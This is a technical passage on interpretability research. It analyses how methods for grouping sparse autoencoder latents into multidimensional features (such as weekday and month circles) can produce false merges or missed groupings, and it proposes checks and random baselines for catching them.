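The Ising couplings are most similar to the trees of Bach and Jordan. Both methods estimate direct links between components. Bach and Jordan allow any distribution for each linked pair but require the links to form trees. The Ising model allows any pattern of links but uses only whether each latent is on or off. Bach and Jordan also estimate the links while they unmix the data, whereas Bhalla and colleagues take the latents as given.

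Bach and Jordan find the best tree for a given unmixing by repeatedly adding the strongest remaining link that doesn't close a loop. Single-linkage clustering, which Engels and colleagues suggest for decoder vectors, also joins clusters by the strongest remaining link between them. The methods differ only in how they measure link strength, with mutual information in the first and cosine similarity in the second. Both can chain together components that have little direct connection.

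All these methods rely on pairwise measures, which can miss a subspace. ISA researchers already knew about this limitation. In ordinary ICA, making every pair of components independent makes them all independent. Póczos and colleagues warn that this isn't true for ISA, although pairwise measures often work in practice.

In a simple case, three components each equal 1 or −1, and the third is always the product of the other two. Every pair is independent, but any two components determine the third. Cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and phi compare only pairs, so they would not group these components by their firing or their energies. An Ising model fits all the components at once but would also miss the group, because it has only pairwise terms and its best fit here has couplings of zero. Nobody has shown that SAE latents behave like this, but if some did, the current procedures would leave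 them ungrouped.

#### ICA inside a cluster

One step in the SAE procedures is almost exactly ICA, but it comes at the end. When Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles to calculate the separability index, they directly solve a two-dimensional ICA problem. ICA keeps the best rotation and discards the dependence that remains, whereas the index keeps only that dependence. The remaining dependence corresponds to the second term of the split ISA objective, which measures how strongly the coordinates of one source depend on each other.

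Their other score, the ε-mixture index, also resembles a step of ICA, because ICA on sparse data tends to find directions in which most values are close to zero.

The definition of a reducible feature allows only rotations and shifts, whereas ICA can also find sources whose directions are not perpendicular, because whitening makes them perpendicular first. Suppose a cluster contains two unrelated one-dimensional features with decoder vectors 50° apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 would link them. ICA would separate them, but no rotation makes the coordinates independent unless the features are normally distributed, so the pair would not be separable under the definition. Whitening each plane before calculating the index would fix this with very little extra computation.

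### Why the separation theorem does not carry over

The theorem does not support grouping SAE latents, even though several steps match, because the proof by Szabó and colleagues needs properties that SAEs lack.

The proof shows that rotating the true source coordinates never lowers their total entropy. It requires an orthogonal unmixing matrix because it uses the fact that the squared entries in every row and column add up to 1. An SAE with 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions has no such matrix. Its latents are also exactly zero most of the time, so they don't have the continuous distributions that the proof's entropies require.

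The proof also assumes independent sources. It uses their independence to bound the entropy of a sum of contributions from different subspaces. Without independence, mixing two sources can give a lower entropy than keeping them apart. Features that exclude each other violate the assumption, and so do features that tend to occur together, such as a day of the week and a time of day. For the two circles, entropy still favours the right axes, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

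Even with independent features and a perfect SAE, the theorem's conclusion would not apply to tiled features. Under the theorem, reordering the ICA components is enough to recover the sources, up to a rotation inside each subspace. If ten latents tile a circle, however, no reordering turns them into its two coordinates. The SAE procedures therefore have to reconstruct the activations and apply PCA, while ICA followed by grouping can stop once it has the groups.

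The closest equivalent for SAEs is the capture theorem by Bhalla and colleagues. If its conditions held, each feature would have a few latents that are all active together, much like ICA's components. But trained SAEs break those conditions, and the theorem covers only the unmixing step. It doesn't show that any measure of dependence would then sort the latents into the right groups.

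## False merges and missed groupings

No theorem guarantees that the groups are correct. A false merge puts latents from two or more separate features in one group. A missed grouping splits the latents of one feature across different groups or leaves them ungrouped. Grouping by decoder angles or by firing statistics can produce either error, and simple arithmetic can predict many of the cases.

Decoder similarity and co-firing can also disagree completely. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE can reconstruct activations exactly even if two of its latents have the same decoder vector but never fire together, or have perpendicular decoder vectors but always fire in proportion to each other. The first could happen if the two latents represent the same direction, one in English text and the other in French. The second could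 happen if the model always adds two perpendicular directions at once and the SAE gives each its own latent. Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the problem. The feature is also one-dimensional in both cases, because every point lies on one ray, so a perfect score on either measure doesn't show that two latents share a multidimensional feature.

### Rings that a threshold breaks or merges

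A cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 groups all seven latents in a flat, evenly spaced ring, but splits a ring of five, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.31. Neighbours in a ring of four have a similarity of 0, as do two perpendicular latents that span the plane of the circle, so no positive threshold groups them.

SAEs may often represent a circular feature with only four latents, spaced at right angles. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary in their synthetic features, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. They think the SAE was using one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half, which gives four on a circle. Clustering by angle would miss every such feature because no two of its latents point in similar directions, so the circles it has found may be the ones that SAEs divided more finely.

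Lowering the threshold would save the smaller rings, but it also makes false merges more likely. Chance alone is not the danger. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 24,575 random vectors would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent. The danger is a direction that many latents share. Suppose that each decoder vector is

$$d_i = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;v_i$$

where $u$ is a direction common to all the latents and $v_i$ is a unit vector in the plane of latent $i$'s circle, perpendicular to $u$. The cosine similarity of two latents is then

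$$d_i \cdot d_j = a^2 + (1-a^2)\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

If the latents belong to circles in perpendicular planes, $v_i \cdot v_j$ is 0 and their similarity is $a^2$. The table shows how a plain threshold of 0.5 groups the latents of two circles as the shared component grows.

| Shared component $a^2$ | Neighbours, seven latents | Neighbours, five latents | Latents of different circles | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
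|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0 | Sevens kept, fives broken |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 | Sevens kept, fives broken |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.40 | All kept and separate |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Circles merged |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Circles merged |

A ring of five stays connected once $a^2$ reaches 0.28, and the two circles merge when $a^2$ reaches 0.5. A ring of four has no range of $a^2$ in which it stays both connected and separate, because its neighbouring latents have a similarity of exactly $a^2$, the same as latents from different circles. Any threshold therefore either breaks the ring or merges it with the other circle.

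These values of $a^2$ are plausible for real features. Latents at 45° to a common axis form a cone with an $a^2$ of 0.5. If a model's weekday and month latents were all at 45° to the same "calendar" axis, a plain threshold of 0.5 would put them in one group. Engels and colleagues saw both false merges and missed groupings when they varied the threshold for the Mistral weekdays.

Dalili and Mahdavi used this plain rule on the published Mistral SAE. They calculated the ratio of a cluster's latents to its dimensions, which measures redundancy but can't detect a merge. A flat ring of seven latents needs two dimensions, and two such rings merged into one cluster need four dimensions for their 14 latents, so the ratio is 3.5 in both cases.

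#### What the two-neighbour rule blocks

The rule that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral, which links each latent only to its two nearest neighbours, also prevents this kind of merge. On a ring of five or more latents, each latent's two neighbours on the ring are more similar to it than any latent from the other circle for any $a^2$ below 1, so both links stay inside the ring.

This protection fails for small rings. Three latents spaced 120° apart can cover a circle, but their similarity to one another is $a^2 - 0.5(1-a^2)$, which is lower than the similarity of $a^2$ between latents in different circles. Each latent's two nearest neighbours are therefore in the other circle, and these links pass the threshold if $a^2$ is at least 0.5.

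The two-nearest-neighbour rule can also cause missed groupings. Suppose an SAE has three nearly identical latents for each day of the week, perhaps for different kinds of sentence. The two nearest neighbours of each Monday latent are the other two Monday latents, so the week splits into seven clusters of three. A plain threshold of 0.5 would have kept all the days in one cluster. This splitting probably didn't happen to the Mistral weekdays, since allowing three or four neighbours made little difference to their cluster.

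One way to check for a false merge is to subtract the cluster's average decoder vector from each decoder vector in the cluster, rescale the results to length 1 and cluster them again. This check uses only the decoder vectors. In the example above, it removes the shared component, so the similarity between the two circles falls to 0 and they separate.

To find broken rings, researchers can look for latents that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, whatever the angles between them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups the latents of a Gemma 2 9B SAE this way, using k-subspace clustering. This method could recover a ring of five latents, because five unrelated vectors would almost never lie in one plane, but not a pair of latents that span a plane, because any two vectors lie in one. When a feature has only as many latents as dimensions, the decoder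 vectors don't show that they form a group, and only firing statistics can reveal it.

### Exclusion that looks like chance

Firing statistics have the opposite weakness. They find spanning latents easily, but they often can't link latents that cover separate parts of a feature. Suppose two latents each fire on a share $p$ of tokens and never on the same one. Their phi coefficient is

$$\varphi = \frac{0 \cdot (1-2p) - p \cdot p}{p\,(1-p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

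If two rare latents never fire together, the correlation between their firings is almost zero, as it is for unrelated latents. The count of joint firings is not much better evidence. Two independent latents that each fire on a fraction $p$ of $N$ tokens fire together on about $Np^2$ tokens, and the chance that they never do is about $e^{-Np^2}$.

| Share of tokens on which each latent fires | $\varphi$ if they never fire together | Chance that independent latents never coincide in a million tokens | Tokens needed to reduce this chance to 5% |
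|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0101 | Practically zero | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | −0.0010 | 37% | 3 million |
| 0.01% | −0.0001 | 99% | 300 million |

The middle row is realistic, since one weekday latent in the GPT-2 SAE fires on 0.092% of tokens. Searching a whole SAE takes still more text, because 24,576 latents form about 302 million pairs. If every latent fired on 0.1% of tokens, it would take about 20 million tokens to bring the expected number of independent pairs that never fire together below one.

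These figures assume that firings are scattered evenly through the text, but many latents fire in bursts. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and each latent's 1,000 firings all fall within ten documents. Two unrelated latents would then have a 90% chance of sharing no documents. Suvorikova and colleagues treat documents, not tokens, as the sampling units when they calculate uncertainty for SAE comparisons, and the same precaution makes sense here.

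There are two ways to make exclusion easier to detect:

- **Count only where a broader latent fires.** Ising couplings make a similar adjustment for all the latents at once. If each day latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, counting only within the tokens of a latent that fires on all seven days lowers $\varphi$ between two days from −0.001 to −0.17. In a million tokens of text, two day latents that were independent within that latent's tokens would coincide about 143 times, so a count of zero is clear evidence.
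- **Test a whole candidate group.** Seven latents have 21 pairs. If they were independent and each fired on 0.1% of tokens, they would produce about 21 joint firings in a million tokens, and the chance of none is below one in a billion. This requires a group to test, which decoder angles can supply.

Mutual exclusion between latents does not show that they share a feature, because latents for unrelated subjects, such as Korean text and Python code, also exclude each other.

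Comparing the effects of removing each latent doesn't help either. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents by removing each one's contribution on every input and comparing the changes in the model's output. Removing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, so two latents that never fire together always have a causal similarity of 0, even if they represent neighbouring parts of one circle. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the activation to new positions in the plane instead of removing latents.

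### Latents that share a word or a subject

In October 2024, a small team ran HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves isolated points unassigned, on the decoder vectors of the GPT-2 SAEs that Engels and colleagues had used. It found a cluster of eight latents in layer 5, seven for days of the week and one for "yesterday". A two-dimensional plot of the cluster showed a circular pattern like the one Engels and colleagues had found. The team also clustered the latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

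Other clusters were groups of related meanings. One in layer 0 contained 17 latents for compass directions such as "northern" and "southern". One in layer 5 contained five latents for different uses of the word "side", and another grouped latents for "points" in the sense of percentages, scores and directions. The team considered these clusters highly interpretable, and they may help a researcher summarize what an SAE contains. But related latents do not necessarily form a multidimensional feature. The uses of "side" have no obvious order or distance, and a token normally has only one of these meanings at a time, so it is simpler to describe them as five one-dimensional features with a common component for the word.

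A false merge can be checked for by counting dimensions. Suppose five latents share a common component and are otherwise unrelated. After their average is subtracted, the decoder vectors still spread about equally in four directions, the most that five vectors can span once centered. A ring of five would need only two. Compass directions form a circle, so if the cluster of compass latents were a feature of that kind, north and south should be on opposite sides once the shared component is removed. The team described what the latents had in common but did not report this test.

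The "yesterday" latent should be checked separately, because one extra latent hardly changes a plot of the seven days. Unlike "Monday", "yesterday" has no fixed place in the week. If its latent shares only the general direction of the weekday latents, tokens for "yesterday" should lie on the axis through the middle of the circle. Plotting these tokens separately would show whether the latent adds a position on the circle or only a related word.

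HDBSCAN also left most latents ungrouped. It clustered at most about 35% of the latents in any GPT-2 layer and fewer than 10% in every Gemma layer. Many of the ungrouped latents may have no partners, but others could belong to a feature divided among only a few latents, which form a sparse cluster by construction. The reported settings also required at least three latents per cluster, so two latents that span a feature could not form a cluster on their own. A researcher could estimate the loss by counting how many latents from a known feature, such as the GPT-2 months, HDBSCAN leaves unassigned.

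### Circles that come from correlated words

A group can also have a clear and meaningful shape without being one feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a simple autoencoder to compress and rebuild lists of which words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of a Wikipedia corpus. The lists covered the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones such as "the". The network had no information about word order and no task that involved the calendar.

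Each word $i$ has a vector $w_i$ in the compressed space, and the network estimates whether the word is present as

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is not. The sum is the interference from other words. If words were unrelated, the network would do best to keep their vectors nearly perpendicular. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so a positive dot product between them makes the estimate for each word more accurate. Correlated words therefore end up with similar vectors.

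This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If every word had a vector of length 1, the squared weights would sum to 10,000. They sum to only 200 in a network that exploits the correlations by projecting the word lists onto their 200 main directions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours this arrangement.

The results resemble the clusters and circles that people find in SAEs. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors clustered by subject, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" lay beside the months they usually appear with. The same circle appeared when the researchers applied PCA to the month columns of the word data before any training.

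A circle of months can come from the statistics of text, even if the model doesn't calculate with dates. Correlation alone could also explain why "winter" falls between December and January on the Mistral circle.

A group of twelve month latents is a false merge in this network, because each month is a separate property that is either present or absent. Several months can be present at once, and a linear decoder could recover them from the compressed vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.98. They are twelve one-dimensional features, and the circle is a side effect of compression. In a language model that uses the angle to answer a question, the group would be a real two-dimensional feature, though the two cases could look identical in a plot.

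Prieto and colleagues use the term "value-coding" for features whose position stands for a quantity that the network reads, and they show how to test for them. They trained one small network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to work out the relative direction of two American cities. The inputs were not correlated with each other, so correlation could not explain any shape in the embeddings. They then removed everything outside the few directions that encoded the quantities:

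| Network | Full accuracy | Only the value directions kept | Only the value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

The weekday plane in Mistral has passed a similar test, but the GPT-2 circles have not, so either explanation could still account for them. An easier first step is to apply PCA to a table of which words appear together. If the ring already appears there, finding it in the decoder vectors adds little evidence that the model uses it.

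Clusters by subject need even more caution. Prieto and colleagues looked only at words that the network reconstructed poorly ($R^2$ below 0.3) and found that they still clustered by meaning. The network had placed these words in the right area before it could represent them individually. If SAE latents behave the same way, a tidy cluster may show little more than that its latents occur in similar texts. These experiments used a small autoencoder. The researchers also found similar clusters and a month circle in a two-layer transformer, but they did not train SAEs on either model.

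### Near-duplicates and dead neighbours

Very similar decoder vectors seem to be the best evidence that an SAE has finely divided a feature. On a flat circle, neighbours have a similarity above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 latents. Michaud and colleagues therefore looked for pairs this similar in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were more similar than random vectors, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had a small excess of 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97.

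Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents. In every case, the nearest neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a feature between them. Many of the live partners fired on single digits or single letters. The team speculates that the SAE had started to tile some feature during training and that one latent of each pair then died because the two had become too close.

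Dead latents can disrupt clustering, even though they add nothing to a group's reconstructed contribution because their activations are always zero. Suppose every latent on a ring has a dead near-copy. Under the two-neighbour rule, each latent on the ring links to its copy and to the nearer of its neighbours on the ring. A gap wider than the gaps on either side of it then gets no link, and a ring with two such gaps splits into two pieces. Removing latents that never fire on a large sample of text before clustering prevents this.

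Live duplicates are a different problem. Michaud and colleagues also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on Inception-v1, an image model, and a meaningful fraction of its latents had a very close neighbour. They note that these could be copies, because a penalty on the sum of activations does little to prevent them. The penalty is the same for one latent with an activation of 1 as for two identical latents with activations of 0.5. A method that uses only angles cannot distinguish a pair of copies from a fine division of a feature. Firing strengths can help distinguish them, because copies fire on the same inputs in roughly constant proportion, while the proportion between neighbours on a ring shifts as the value changes.

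### Latents that serve two features

The errors described so far involve latents that each belong to one feature. Bhalla and colleagues warn about latents that respond to several features, and a single such latent can merge two groups. Suppose its decoder vector points halfway between perpendicular weekday and month directions. Its cosine similarity to each is 0.71, above a threshold of 0.5, so it links the two rings.

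The two-neighbour rule does not stop this merge. The latent has a similarity of 0.71 to both its closest weekday and its closest month. If the seven weekdays and twelve months lie in flat rings, its similarity to any other latent is at most 0.61, so its two links go to one weekday and one month. Because the method then takes connected components, this one latent merges the 19 others into one group.

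The Louvain method can keep two groups separate when a single latent links them, but it still assigns that latent to only one group. If the weekday group gets it, the month group loses part of its reconstruction. The weekday group also gains false points, since the latent fires on tokens that name a month. The filter that discards tokens on which no latent in the group fires would not remove those tokens.

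A researcher can find latents that bridge two groups by removing one latent at a time and checking whether its cluster splits into two sizeable parts. If the removed latent fires on tokens for both features, it should belong to both groups. The standard procedures don't allow this, but a researcher can assign it to both by hand.

A more direct test is possible when the features are already known. In their synthetic experiments, Bhalla and colleagues discarded each latent's weakest activations, then counted the latent as part of a manifold if it still fired on at least 10% of the points where the manifold was present. Applying the same rule to every known feature would show which latents belong to more than one. In a language model, this test covers only the few features that have labelled prompts.

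### Checks and what they require

The table matches each error with a check. Most checks need only the SAE and some text, but the check for correlated words requires a task the model can do.

| Error | Check | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A ring with few latents breaks up | Look for latents in a common subspace | Decoder vectors, and more latents than dimensions |
| Two perpendicular spanning latents stay apart | Co-activation on single tokens | Firing counts |
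| Two circles merge through a shared direction | Subtract the group's average and cluster again | Decoder vectors |
| Latents that exclude each other look unrelated | Count within a broader latent's tokens, or test the group jointly | Millions of tokens for rare latents |
| Words with related meanings form a group | Compare the number of dimensions with the number of latents | Decoder vectors |
| Correlated words form a circle | Move the activation within the plane | A task that depends on the feature |
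| Dead or duplicate latents distort a cluster | Remove dead latents and compare firing strengths | Activations on a large sample of text |
| A shared latent joins two features | Remove latents one at a time | Decoder vectors and example texts |

### Random groups as a baseline

Each of these checks examines one group, but a researcher can also estimate how often a whole procedure is wrong by running it on groups known to be meaningless. Levinson did this when searching Gemma 2 9B for simplexes, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra whose corners stand for distinct states. A model could represent the probabilities of three states as a point inside a triangle, closer to the corners of the more likely states.

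Levinson divided the SAE's 16,384 latents into 512 clusters, and separately into 768, then fitted a simplex to the reconstructed points of each candidate cluster. Thirteen clusters passed his geometric screen. When he randomly sorted the latents into groups of the same sizes, three groups passed the same screen. If meaningless clusters pass as often as these random groups did, about 3 of the 13 could have passed by chance.

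The next test was whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next token better than the best single latent in the group does. Five of the 13 real clusters passed on points near the corners, points in the interior, or both. According to the text and the reported values, none of the three random groups passed, although a table caption says one did.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. If random groups passed as often as the real ones, at 5 in 13, there would be a 23% chance that all three failed. The random groups were also large, at 17, 47 and 51 latents, while the real clusters had between 4 and 26. A larger group is more likely to contain a latent that predicts well alone, which makes the test harder to pass.

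The other tests barely separated real groups from random ones. Levinson moved activations towards the corners of each simplex and asked another language model whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. The best random group scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight real clusters that qualified for this test. The eighth cluster, six latents related to grammatical person, scored 0.419 and was the only cluster that also passed a prediction test.

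The steering result is a reason not to accept a group of latents just because an intervention on it has some effect. Pushing activations along the directions of 50 unrelated latents can also change the text in ways that fit a description. Comparing each candidate with many random groups of the same size would give a much better estimate of the error rate than three groups can.
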